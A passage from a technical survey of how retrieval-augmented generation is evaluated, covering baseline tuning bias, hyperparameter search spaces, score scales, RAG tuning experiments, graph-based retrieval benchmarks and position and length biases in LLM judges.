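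In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions and compared ways of reporting the tuned score. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was, on average, between 1.0 and 3.1 points above their reference value. But that reference is close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts, because it gives a prompt that scores 40% only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. Some of the excess is therefore a real advantage of the best prompt.

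Another of their comparisons better estimates the luck involved. They repeatedly chose the best-scoring prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The average was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for both. This difference slightly overstates the luck, because choosing on half as many questions sometimes picks a worse prompt.

Holding out questions also leaves fewer of them for the final score, which makes that score noisier. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, warns that a simple holdout gives unreliable results. Repeating the split several times and averaging the results, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the score depend less on any one split.

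### The choice of search space

The formula for the best of n tries assumes a fixed set of possible configurations. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show that researchers' choice of that set can reverse a conclusion. Their example compares optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training, on an image classifier. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the related heavy ball method, and Adam, which adapts its step sizes as it goes.

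When the search varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD reached higher test accuracy than Adam. When the search also varied ε, a constant in Adam's update rule, all the optimizers performed about equally well. Whether SGD appeared better than Adam therefore depended on which settings the search varied. Statistical significance didn't prevent this, since a confidence interval can't account for settings that nobody tried.

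RAG comparisons can have the same problem. Even a long search over chunk sizes and values of k would not have tried the query decomposition that made Cochran's second pipeline perform almost as well as the wiki. Reporting "we tuned the baseline over 200 configurations" is much less informative if all 200 retrieve only once.

Cooper and colleagues formalise the danger by imagining a demon that wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can choose any permitted search settings and random seeds, run searches, and delete results it doesn't like. Write p for "SGD beats Adam" and B p for "the researcher concludes p". The symbol ◊ₜ means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to produce an outcome, using at most time t on average. A method of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if, for every claim p,

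not (◊ₜ B p and ◊ₜ B not-p).

The demon must not be able to produce whichever conclusion it likes. It represents the worst case, but a well-meaning researcher can also choose a misleading search space by accident.

Their defence is to conclude p only if the results support p and no search within the time limit could have led to the opposite conclusion. They prove that this rule is always safe, but nobody can usually check every possible search. They therefore propose a version for random search. A researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The guarantee requires

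R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

where γ limits how different two permitted search distributions can be. If the permitted searches differ much, the required number of groups grows very quickly with K.

They relaxed the rule for their experiment. They ran 200 trials per optimizer, drew small subsamples 10,000 times, and counted how often the majority supported each conclusion. In 78.8% of the draws, the majority found that SGD did not beat Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would accept that result, but one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion.

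The defence protects against contradictory conclusions but does not establish which algorithm is better. It also requires agreement on which searches are permitted. That would be hard to reach for RAG, because people disagree about whether a pipeline that writes its own sub-questions still counts as ordinary retrieval.

### Tuning only the baseline

Researchers worried about weak baselines can create the opposite bias by tuning the baseline more than the competing design. Suppose the competing design is better, with configurations that average 64 against the baseline's 60, and both have a standard deviation of 3. If one design's score is the best of 20 configurations and the other's comes from a single configuration, the expected gap depends on which design got the 20.

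| | Baseline, one try | Baseline, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing system, one try | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| Competing system, best of 20 | 9.6 | 4.0 |

A sceptic who knows RAG well can easily produce the −1.6 by tuning RAG carefully but running the other system's public code with its default settings, and then report that the advantage has disappeared. The bias is smaller if the other system's developers already tuned those defaults, but papers often don't report how much tuning the developers did. Cochran's follow-up has the same weakness because only RAG got a second attempt.

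Dodge and colleagues point out that a comparison with unequal tuning is more informative when the system with the smaller tuning budget wins, because more tuning for the winner won't overturn the result. If the system with the larger budget wins, its lead may come from the design, the tuning or both. So a new design that stays ahead of a heavily tuned RAG pipeline has passed a hard test. If the tuned pipeline catches up, that shows retrieval can reach the score, but not that the designs are equally good.

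Giving both sides the same number of tuning tries helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Dodge and colleagues note that years of experience may have already narrowed the search to sensible ranges for a familiar model, while a new model's ranges still have to be explored. Scores may also vary more across one design's configurations than across the other's. If both designs average 60 but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 3, the expected best of 20 tries is 69.3 for the first and 65.6 for the second. A team that can run 20 tries should therefore expect the first design to lead by 3.7 points, while a team with one try should expect no lead.

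### Points, percentages and ceilings

Even with fair tuning, the reported size of a gap depends on how the researcher expresses it. Absolute gain is the difference in points between the two systems' scores. Relative gain divides that difference by the baseline's score, and error reduction divides it by the baseline's error rate.

| Baseline → competing system | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Error reduction |
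|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 30 | 10 points | 50% | 12.5% |
| 60 → 72 | 12 points | 20% | 30% |
| 90 → 95 | 5 points | 5.6% | 50% |

Each comparison ranks first on one measure. The choice of measure also affects how much a stronger baseline appears to matter. In the opening example, the competing system scored 80 and tuning raised the baseline from 60 to 75. That closed 75% of the gap in points, 80% in relative gain and 60% in error reduction. In the example where better retrieval widened the gap from 18 points to 27, the relative gain stayed at 60%.

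*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) reports a similar spread in real data. Accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on an easy part of a benchmark but only from 57% to 66% on real examples. The share of the benchmark gap that failed to carry over to real examples was 78.5% when measured in percentage points and 60.0% when measured as error reduction. The effect appeared on every scale the researchers tried, which is good evidence that it isn't an artefact of the scale, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

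Fuhr goes further and calls relative improvements of average scores inappropriate. The objection is especially strong for a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, because that scale has no true zero. Even a difference in points is meaningful only if the step from 3 to 4 represents as much improvement as the step from 9 to 10, and the 94% figure for Cochran's wiki depends on that assumption.

Differences between scores also shrink near the top of a scale. An improvement that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 raises a score of 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points, but raises a score of 90% to only 96%, a gain of 6. If researchers upgrade both systems, the gap in points may therefore shrink even though the new design helps as much as before. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) explains that with small test sets, random variation can exceed the remaining difference between the best systems.

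Converting scores to log-odds can undo the compression, but it can't recover differences that the test never recorded. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows this with simulated exams. When the exam was so easy that a quarter of the examinees answered everything correctly, the rank correlation for the top fifth was 0.276 on a standard scale, down from 0.545 when almost nobody had a perfect score. An alternative scale was not meaningfully better, at 0.281, because no scale can separate people who gave identical answers. Similarly, if a judge gives two systems 10 out of 10, telling them apart requires harder questions or a finer grading scheme.

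## How far tuning can improve a retrieval baseline

The invented examples above used a standard deviation of 3 points between configurations. Several experiments have measured the real spread by running many RAG configurations on the same questions. The spread depends mostly on which parts the experimenters varied. Chunk size and similar settings were usually worth a few points, while a different reader or an added reranker was often worth about ten.

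### 162 versions of one pipeline

*An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Orbach, Eytan and colleagues, 2025) tested all 162 combinations of five settings on five document collections: chunk size (256, 384 or 512 tokens), overlap between chunks (none or 25%), embedding model (three options), number of passages (3, 5 or 10) and reader (three models of similar size). Every configuration used a single vector search, with no keyword search, reranker or query decomposition.

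The table gives scores out of 100 from an LLM judge, with worst and best taken from the development questions. The last two columns show how much the average score moved when only the reader changed and when only the most influential retrieval setting changed.

| Collection | Worst | Average | Best | Best minus average | Effect of reader | Largest retrieval effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIArxiv (machine-learning papers) | 36 | 47 | 62 | 15 | 9.3 | 2.0 (chunk size) |
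| BioASQ (biomedical) | 43 | 49 | 56 | 7 | 7.8 | 1.5 (embedding model) |
| MiniWiki (Wikipedia, short answers) | 32 | 44 | 51 | 7 | 13.1 | 1.3 (embedding model) |
| ClapNQ (Wikipedia, long answers) | 46 | 51 | 57 | 6 | 5.6 | 3.9 (embedding model) |
| WatsonxQA (product documentation) | 52 | 63 | 76 | 13 | 11.5 | 2.6 (number of passages) |

Switching from a randomly chosen configuration to the best one would raise the score by 6 to 15 points on average. Luck probably inflates the two largest gains, those on AIArxiv and WatsonxQA, because these datasets had only 41 and 45 development questions and their scores had standard errors of up to 3 points.

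The reader had by far the largest effect. But both sides of a comparison normally use the same reader, so only the retrieval settings could close a gap between them, and these had much smaller effects. If their average effects added up, moving every retrieval setting from its worst value to its best would add 1.5 points on MiniWiki and 5.7 on AIArxiv, with the other collections in between. That sum ignores interactions between settings, some of which were statistically significant.

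Orbach and colleagues also compared five ways of finding a good configuration without trying all 162. Two were random search and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which uses the scores so far to choose promising configurations. The other three were greedy methods that choose one setting at a time. One began with the reader and the embedding model, and two followed the order of the pipeline, beginning with retrieval. The researchers gave each search ten trials and repeated it ten times.

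On held-out questions, about ten trials were enough to match the full grid, and they improved on the first configuration tried by up to 20%. Random search did about as well as TPE. The best reader appears in a third of the configurations, so ten random picks include it more than 98% of the time. Much of the improvement came from finding the best of the three readers, which is also why the greedy method that started with the models was fastest. On MiniWiki, it could find a top configuration in three trials.

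The best reader depends on the metric. On MiniWiki, Llama beat Granite by 13 points according to the LLM judge but lost by more than 20 on token recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. The prompts may have contributed, since Granite was told to give a detailed answer and Llama was limited to 150 words. A baseline can do well on one measure and poorly on another, as decomposition did in Cochran's study.

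### Larger search spaces

In *Agentic AutoRAG*, Strand, Jakob and colleagues (2026) searched a much larger space that included 35 readers, 13 embedding models, four rerankers, hybrid search and several kinds of query expansion, including decomposition. A language-model agent reads which questions the last configuration failed and whether retrieval or the reader was at fault, then proposes the next configuration. They compared this system with random search, TPE, and a pipeline built without any trials by taking the top-rated option for each part from a database of public benchmark results.

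The figures below are the percentages of answers to 300 held-out questions that an LLM judge marked correct, averaged over ten repeats. Questions in all three datasets combine several facts, which come from Wikipedia in HotpotQA and MuSiQue and from news articles in MultiHop-RAG.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated parts, no trials | 70.2 | 25.4 | 54.4 |
| Random search, 30 trials | 77.4 | 27.0 | 70.6 |
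| TPE, 30 trials | 78.4 | 30.1 | 72.4 |
| Agent, first 10 trials | 81.7 | 30.3 | 77.3 |
| Agent, 30 trials | 82.5 | 33.0 | 79.0 |

The agent's configurations beat the untested one by 12.3, 7.6 and 24.6 points. Leads of that size would be respectable for a new architecture, but here both systems are RAG pipelines. An engineer could reasonably describe a pipeline built from the top-rated parts as state of the art, yet on MultiHop-RAG it scored 16 points below the result of 30 random tries.

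The experiment doesn't show how much of these gains came from retrieval and how much from the choice of reader. Strand and colleagues note that the agent's trials favoured more capable and more expensive readers. So 24.6 points is an upper estimate of what better retrieval alone could have added on that benchmark, and the true figure could be far lower.

Tuning was also limited by the pipelines in the search space, and more trials would not have changed that. MuSiQue questions can need four steps, each depending on the answer to the one before, but every pipeline used a single round of retrieval. Strand and colleagues blame this for the low scores on MuSiQue. If a system that retrieves repeatedly beat their best score of 33.0 by a wide margin, poor tuning of the baseline would be a less convincing explanation for the gap than it would be on HotpotQA.

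The agent beat random search by 5 to 8 points with the same 30 trials. A version without the benchmark database or the failure diagnosis came within about 3 points of the full agent on all three benchmarks, so most of the advantage came from letting a language model choose the next configuration. This gives a rough estimate of how much an experienced tuner helps, which the number of trials doesn't measure. The first ten trials cost only $1.48 to $2.92 per run.

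Chen and colleagues held the reader constant by using the same small model throughout. Their 13 search methods could change query rewriting, chunking, retrieval, reranking and passage pruning. After 30 trials each on HotpotQA, the methods' average answer scores ranged from 0.307 to 0.417 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this spread is noise, because repeats of a single method had standard deviations of up to 0.07. On SQuAD v2, the averages ranged only from 0.200 to 0.231. Six methods, including random search, each came first on at least one of the seven datasets. The influential settings also differed between datasets, with HotpotQA scores sensitive to the number of passages retrieved and TriviaQA scores to query rewriting and pruning. A configuration tuned on one benchmark may therefore be a poor baseline on another.

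More sophisticated methods of searching for retrieval settings soon bring little further improvement. *IRAH* (Cardei, Singh et al., 2026) tuned retrieval alone on four benchmarks and measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. Searching a fixed grid of 108 configurations gave an average score of 0.467 on held-out questions. The paper's own method, in which a language model proposes configurations based on what worked on other datasets, averaged 0.482 after trying 50. Nearly all of the difference came from one benchmark of financial questions, and the two methods scored within 0.005 of each other on the other three. *Beyond Grid Search* (Afzal, Zheng and Matthes, 2026) likewise found that gains levelled off as the tuning budget grew. A moderate search over a good set of options seems to achieve most of the possible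 improvement, so the choice of options matters more than the search method.

### Corrective retrieval on financial reports

Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, compared whole retrieval strategies on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents that mix text and tables. They report results for nine strategies, although they give the number as ten in the abstract. In one of the nine, corrective retrieval, a language model grades each of the first five documents the search returns. If it finds none relevant, it rewrites the query and the system searches again.

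The measure below is Recall@5, the percentage of questions for which the right document is among the first five.

| Strategy | Recall@5 | Lead of corrective retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense search with a model-written hypothetical answer | 54.4 | +11.4 |
| Dense search | 58.7 | +7.1 |
| Dense search with added document summaries | 61.5 | +4.3 |
| Several rewordings of the query, merged | 64.0 | +1.8 |
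| BM25 | 64.4 | +1.4 |
| Corrective retrieval | 65.8 | – |
| Hybrid search | 69.5 | −3.7 |
| Hybrid search with added document summaries | 71.7 | −5.9 |
| Hybrid search with a reranker | 81.6 | −15.8 |

Adding corrective retrieval to hybrid search, already a strong retriever, lowered recall by 3.7 points. Plain hybrid search is the baseline that isolates the effect of the correction, because the corrective system was built on hybrid search. A paper that used only dense search as its baseline could have reported that corrective retrieval adds 7 points.

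This may be because the system often rewrote queries that had already found the right document. It rewrote the query for 14,569 questions, but plain hybrid search had left the right document out of the top five for only 7,188. If the first search was the same in both systems, at least half of the rewrites were for questions whose right document was already in the top five. The system was supposed to keep the better of its two rounds of results, but it must sometimes have kept the worse one. A more accurate grader might reverse the result. The original corrective design also searched the web, a step this version replaced with the rewritten query. Akarsu and colleagues did not try adding correction to the reranked pipeline.

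Even the formula for merging two result lists mattered. Hybrid search rose from 69.5 to 71.6 when the experimenters changed the constant in reciprocal rank fusion from 60 to 10, and to 72.6 when they averaged the two searches' scores instead. Either change improved hybrid search by more than corrective retrieval's lead over BM25.

The paper's test of reranker depth is harder to trust as evidence of how many candidates a reranker needs. Reranking 20 candidates gave a recall of only 45.8, which the paper attributes to the right document often being missing from those 20. But in the paper's own results, hybrid search's first 20 included the right document for 87.7% of questions, so something else must have gone wrong in that run.

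Gains in recall also carry over only partly to answers. With GPT-4.1 mini as the reader, 25.1% of numerical answers were correct with BM25, 25.7% with dense search and 28.2% with hybrid search. Dense search found the right document less often than BM25 but still led to slightly more correct answers. When the experimenters supplied the right document directly, the reader got 35.0% correct, so retrieval tuning is unlikely to add much more than 10 points to the BM25 pipeline with that reader. Replacing the reader with GPT-5.4 while keeping hybrid search added 6.4 points. The paper gives no answer scores for the reranked pipeline, so it is unknown how much its 12-point gain in recall would improve answers.

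### When more evidence lowers the score

Tuning a retrieval baseline to pass on more text can make it steadily worse, as *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) shows in one case. The test gives a model a history of 455 numbered statements in which later ones replace earlier ones. For example, an early statement might name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one might name Thomas Kyd, who then counts as the correct answer.

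Retrieving less text can improve a retrieval baseline. In one test, BM25 picked statements from a history, and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, used them to answer 100 questions. Accuracy was 45% with a budget of 64 tokens (about four statements), 40% with 128, 36% with 256 and 32% with 512. The newest statement was in the retrieved text for every question at every budget, so missing evidence can't explain the drop. The model answered 14 questions correctly at 64 tokens but not at 512, and only one at 512 but not at 64, which is very unlikely to be chance. On a longer history of 2,310 statements, accuracy also fell, from 69% at 64 tokens to 58% at 512.

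The same model scored 37% when it read the entire short history, about 7,000 tokens. That is 8 points below retrieval with a 64-token budget and 5 points above retrieval with a 512-token budget. With only 100 questions, either margin could be due to chance, but a researcher who chose the larger budget to be generous to retrieval would have reported that reading everything worked better.

Most of the errors were on the 74 questions that had an outdated answer in the history. When the experimenters gave the model one relevant statement and three unrelated ones, it answered all 74 correctly. When they replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one, it answered only 33 correctly. In the earlier test, the outdated statement was present at every budget, so the decline from 45% to 32% must have come from the additional text, which made it even harder to choose between the current and outdated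 statements.

The effect may be much smaller in practice. The larger Qwen3-14B lost 12 percentage points in the four-statement test, compared with 55 for Qwen2.5-7B. The "new" facts were also false, so the outdated answer was often the one the model had learned in training. The experiment therefore can't separate a preference for old statements from a preference for familiar ones. But the best number of passages also varied in ordinary documents. In Orbach and colleagues' grid, three passages beat ten by 2.6 points on WatsonxQA, while ten beat three by 1.8 on AIArxiv.

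### Tuning the competing system too

These experiments varied retrieval pipelines, so they show the range of scores a baseline can reach. If a new design leads RAG by 4 points and ordinary tuning moves RAG by 10 on the same benchmark, the lead is weak evidence for the design. The experiments don't measure how large the gap would be if both sides were tuned the same way, because none of the searches included a graph index, wiki or agent memory. Strand and colleagues list graph-based and agentic pipelines as future work.

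In *AutoRAGTuner*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned both a plain RAG pipeline and HippoRAG, a graph-based system that ranks passages by spreading importance outwards from the entities in the question. For plain RAG, the software searched over chunk size and overlap, starting from no chunking. For HippoRAG, it searched over a damping factor in the ranking formula and two similarity thresholds that decide when two names count as related, starting from the settings in the original HippoRAG paper.

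Tuning used 200 HotpotQA questions, and the evaluation used 1,000 other HotpotQA questions and 1,000 from a similar dataset. Tuning raised Recall@5 by 5% to 8% across the two pipelines, plain RAG and HippoRAG, and raised F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by up to 4%. HippoRAG's published settings were therefore not its best ones, at least with the models used here, so tuning only plain RAG would have biased the comparison against HippoRAG.

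The experiment is too small to show which design gains more from tuning. It varied two settings in one system and three in the other, and it did not add a reranker or query decomposition to plain RAG, the changes that mattered most elsewhere. The systems also started from different configurations, one with the values its developers chose and the other with unsplit documents, so equal percentage gains would not mean they had equal room to improve.

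## Benchmarks of graph-based retrieval against plain retrieval

HippoRAG, the graph-based system that *AutoRAGTuner* tuned, outperformed the plain retrievers of 2024 on two of three benchmarks. When its developers compared it with a newer embedding model a year later, it scored lower on two of the three. Other researchers have since compared graph systems with plain RAG under matched settings, with new questions, or with more careful judging. Many of the reported leads shrank, but some remained.

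### How a graph index finds passages

Developers began using graphs to answer questions whose evidence is spread across several documents. Suppose the council minutes record that Harlow & Sons repaired the Mill Lane footbridge, and the budget lists only a payment to Harlow & Sons. A search for the cost of the repair may miss the budget because it doesn't mention the bridge. In a graph, both documents connect to the contractor, so a search that starts at the footbridge can reach the budget.

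*Dissecting GraphRAG* (Nishida, Munne et al., 2026) describes one common pipeline. A model records each relation as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Harlow & Sons, repaired, Mill Lane footbridge), and the system merges mentions of the same entity across documents. A clustering algorithm divides the resulting graph into communities of closely linked entities, and the system produces a report on each community using a language model or a fixed template. To answer a question, the system retrieves pieces of these reports.

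Microsoft's GraphRAG, a well-known system of this kind, has two search modes. Local search retrieves individual entities and reports on small communities. Global search retrieves only high-level reports. It suits questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes?", which no single passage answers.

HippoRAG uses its graph differently, to rank the original passages. As Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024) explain in *HippoRAG*, a language model picks out the names in a question, and the system matches each name to the most similar entity in the graph. It then runs Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that simulates a walker who follows links at random but keeps jumping back to the question's entities. Entities close to several of those starting points receive the most visits. Each passage then gets the score

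Σ (share of visits to the entity) × (number of times the entity occurs in the passage)

where the sum runs over all entities in the graph. A single search can therefore connect facts that are several links apart. IRCoT, a method that alternates between retrieving and reasoning, can also connect them, but its retrieval cost 10 to 30 times as much as HippoRAG's and took 6 to 13 times as long.

### HippoRAG against two generations of retrievers

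The strongest plain retriever in the 2024 paper was ColBERTv2, which compares questions and passages word by word using vectors. The 2025 paper, *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues), introduced HippoRAG 2 and compared it and the original HippoRAG with larger embedding models, the strongest of which was NV-Embed-v2. The table gives Recall@5, the percentage of needed passages that appear among the first five retrieved, on 1,000 questions per benchmark.

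| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2, 2024 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| HippoRAG, 2024 | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| **HippoRAG's lead** | **+2.7** | **+20.9** | **−1.6** |
| NV-Embed-v2, 2025 | 69.7 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| HippoRAG, re-run in 2025 | 53.2 | 90.4 | 77.3 |
| **HippoRAG's lead** | **−16.5** | **+13.9** | **−17.2** |
| HippoRAG 2, 2025 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| **HippoRAG 2's lead** | **+5.0** | **+13.9** | **+1.8** |

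The two papers' tests are closely comparable. GTR, an older embedding model, has the same scores in both papers on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. But BM25, a standard baseline, scored 2 to 3 points higher in the later paper, a difference almost as large as HippoRAG's original lead on MuSiQue.

The 2025 re-run also used the new embedding model in HippoRAG, along with a newer language model to build its graph. HippoRAG's scores changed by less than 1.5 points on every benchmark, while replacing ColBERTv2 with NV-Embed-v2 raised plain retrieval's scores by 8 to 21 points. HippoRAG uses embeddings only to match names with one another, so it gains little from a model that embeds whole passages better.

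HippoRAG kept two thirds of its lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 2024 HippoRAG paper had already noted that this benchmark's questions center on named entities, which suits a graph of entities. On the other two benchmarks, HippoRAG loses much of the context around each name.

HippoRAG 2 addresses this by adding the passages to the graph and starting the search partly from those whose embeddings resemble the question's. It also matches the whole question to triples and has a language model discard irrelevant ones. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed the passages from the graph, recall fell to 63.7 on MuSiQue and 88.9 on HotpotQA, below NV-Embed-v2 alone. On those benchmarks, the graph therefore outperforms embedding search over passages only when it includes that kind of search.

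HippoRAG 2's lead seems to add to the gains from a better retriever, at least over a small range. On MuSiQue, it beat three embedding models by 5.2, 5.6 and 5.0 points when it used the same model as each baseline, even though the baselines' scores ranged from 63.6 to 69.7. If its graph mainly repaired mistakes that a better embedding model avoids, the lead should have shrunk as the baseline improved. But none of the baselines had a reranker or query decomposition, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead would remain against a pipeline that included them.

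HippoRAG 2's lead over NV-Embed-v2 is also smaller in answer quality than in retrieval. With the same reader model, its F1 score was higher by 2.9 points on MuSiQue, 9.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.2 on HotpotQA.

### Equal settings and unequal amounts of text

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) tests several graph designs under the same conditions. In the 2026 conference version, every system uses chunks of about 256 tokens, the same OpenAI embedding model and the same readers, and retrieves the top ten items. GPT-4o-mini builds the graphs. Tests with a reranker use the same one for every system that supports it. The RAG baseline is a single vector search.

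The table shows results with the smaller reader, Llama 3.1 8B. The first two rows are F1 scores and the other two are percentages of correct answers.

| | Plain RAG | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft GraphRAG, local | Microsoft GraphRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 64.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 |
| MultiHop-RAG (combining news articles) | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 64.4 |
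| NovelQA (questions about novels) | 57.1 | 56.5 | 53.0 | 39.2 |

Plain RAG scored highest on questions about single facts and narrowly led these graph systems on novels, while HippoRAG 2 scored highest on the two benchmarks that require combining facts. Reranking and iterative retrieval raised most scores without changing which systems led on Natural Questions. On MultiHop-RAG, graph systems usually stayed ahead with these additions.

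The leads on MultiHop-RAG depend heavily on the type of question. On questions about the order or timing of events, plain RAG answered 30.7% correctly and HippoRAG 2 answered 49.9%. On questions that the collection can't answer, where the correct response is "insufficient information", plain RAG scored 96.0%, HippoRAG 2 scored 85.7% and global search scored 19.3%. Broad summaries often led the reader model to answer when it should have declined.

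The top-ten rule gave local graph search more text than plain RAG. Plain RAG's ten chunks came to about 3,600 tokens on MultiHop-RAG. Local graph search retrieved ten entities with their descriptions, relations and community summaries, which came to about 9,800 tokens. Han and colleagues therefore ran plain RAG again with enough extra chunks to match that length, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the reader.

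| MultiHop-RAG, % correct | Plain RAG, ten chunks | Plain RAG, matched tokens | Local graph search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 94.9 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Comparison | 56.3 | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| Timing of events | 25.7 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Unanswerable | 91.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 71.0 | 71.2 |

In this experiment, adding passages without changing the retriever cut the overall gap by 97%, from 5.40 points to 0.16. Cochran's comparison had left open whether extra passages alone could close such a gap.

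Han and colleagues conclude that retrieved length can't explain all the differences between the designs. This is true for questions about timing, where the graph design's lead fell from 23 points to 5 once retrieved lengths were matched. But length explains nearly all of the difference in overall score. They tested only one graph design this way on this benchmark and did not repeat the experiment for HippoRAG 2.

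### Questions that suit a graph

A benchmark can also favour one design through its choice of questions. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, found that the questions in two influential graph evaluations had little to do with the documents. A language model had written them from a description of the collection, which combined the beginning and end of each document. One question for the first Harry Potter novel was about which quantitative methods can predict box office success, and no retrieval system can answer that from the novel.

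The questions also covered little of the novel. In a set of 150, Zeng and colleagues counted 11 distinct entities, mostly minor characters from the opening pages. They generated 150 replacements by sampling entities, relations and larger groups from a knowledge graph and giving a language model the matching source text. The replacements mentioned 64 entities. Forty people rated samples of both sets from 1 to 5 on whether the questions could be answered from the novel. The original questions averaged 2.92 and the replacements 4.40.

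*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing benchmarks mostly test whether systems can collect scattered facts, and seldom whether they can work out how the facts relate, which is what graphs are supposed to help with. Its benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, uses medical guidelines and novels from before the twentieth century. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from finding a single fact to creative writing, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article.

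The benchmark compared seven graph systems with plain RAG, run with and without a reranker. The median and best graph scores below are calculated separately for each row. Accuracy is a combined score for how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning and in facts.

| Task and collection | Plain RAG with reranker | Median graph system | Best graph system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts, novels | 60.9 | 52.9 | 60.1 |
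| Single facts, medical | 64.7 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Complex reasoning, novels | 42.9 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Complex reasoning, medical | 58.6 | 55.9 | 62.0 |
| Summaries, novels | 51.3 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| Summaries, medical | 65.8 | 59.9 | 67.9 |
| Creative writing, novels | 38.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
| Creative writing, medical | 60.6 | 64.4 | 68.1 |

The last column somewhat overstates the advantage of graphs because it compares the best of seven graph systems with a single baseline. The median graph system scored lower than plain RAG on single facts in both collections, and on reasoning and summaries in the medical collection. Lucky selection can't explain the whole advantage, though, because HippoRAG 2 was the best graph system in six of the eight rows.

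HippoRAG 2's 10-point lead on reasoning about novels is among the strongest evidence for graph-based retrieval. Its prompts averaged 1,008 tokens, against 879 for plain RAG, so a large difference in the amount of text can't explain the lead. But plain RAG's prompts were short, and Xiang and colleagues did not test whether more passages would have helped it, as they did on MultiHop-RAG.

Retrieving more of the necessary evidence did not always lead to better answers in this benchmark. On the same reasoning questions, the first HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of that evidence and reranked RAG retrieved 64.5%, but HippoRAG's answers scored 4 points lower. HippoRAG's prompts were about eight times as long as plain RAG's and contained more irrelevant text.

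Two results complicate the claim that graphs help with harder tasks. The graph systems' leads on reasoning and summaries were much smaller on the medical guidelines than on the novels, even though the benchmark includes the guidelines because their structure is more explicit. The reranker lowered plain RAG's accuracy on creative questions about novels from 41.5 to 38.3. On those questions, the best graph system led plain RAG by 10.0 points when plain RAG used the reranker and by 6.8 when it didn't.

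The way researchers write questions may also favour graphs. Xiang and colleagues turned the documents into networks of concepts, then wrote questions from parts of those networks. Zeng and colleagues also started from a graph when writing their replacement questions, although they added the source text to limit the graph's influence. Questions written by following links between entities tend to be answerable in the same way, and real users may ask such questions less often.

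### Judges that favour the first or longer answer

Many evaluations of graph-based retrieval have no reference answers. Instead, an LLM judge picks the better of two systems' answers to each question, and the researchers report how often each system wins. Zeng and colleagues identify three biases in this procedure.

Position bias favours an answer because of where it appears, usually first. Length bias favours the longer answer. One test compared pairs of answers from LightRAG, a popular graph system, and corrected for position. The answers averaged about 200 tokens, and a length difference of 25 tokens could produce a difference of more than 50 percentage points in win rate. Trial bias is the random variation between repeated evaluations. In five comparisons of plain RAG with FastGraphRAG on the same questions, each system won twice and they tied once.

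In their simplest demonstration, Zeng and colleagues compared LightRAG with itself. They generated two sets of answers to the same questions, always put the set with longer answers first, and used the standard judging procedure. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, one set won 90% to 10%. There was also a winner with each of four other judge models. Any system could therefore appear to have a large advantage if its answers were longer and always came first. According to Zeng and colleagues, the original evaluation gave LightRAG both benefits against plain RAG.

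In their replacement procedure, the judge scores each pair of answers in both orders and can call a tie, and the whole evaluation is repeated 25 times. To remove length bias, they have the system with the shorter answer write a longer one, and they discard the 15% of pairs whose lengths still differ too much. LightRAG's two sets of answers scored about evenly under this procedure.

They then used their new questions to test three graph systems against plain RAG on three collections of textbooks. On the agriculture collection, LightRAG's developers had reported a 66.7% win rate over plain RAG, and the new evaluation found 39.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the original one excluded ties. If 20% of the new results were ties, plain RAG won about 41%, so the two systems were roughly level, whereas LightRAG had led by 33 points in the original evaluation.

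The other two graph systems kept small leads. Averaged over the three collections, FastGraphRAG came first, followed by Microsoft's GraphRAG, plain RAG and LightRAG. Each of the top two led plain RAG by less than 8 points, measured as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Graph systems did relatively better on larger collections and on questions that drew on many connected entities, and their answers were more comprehensive than plain RAG's.

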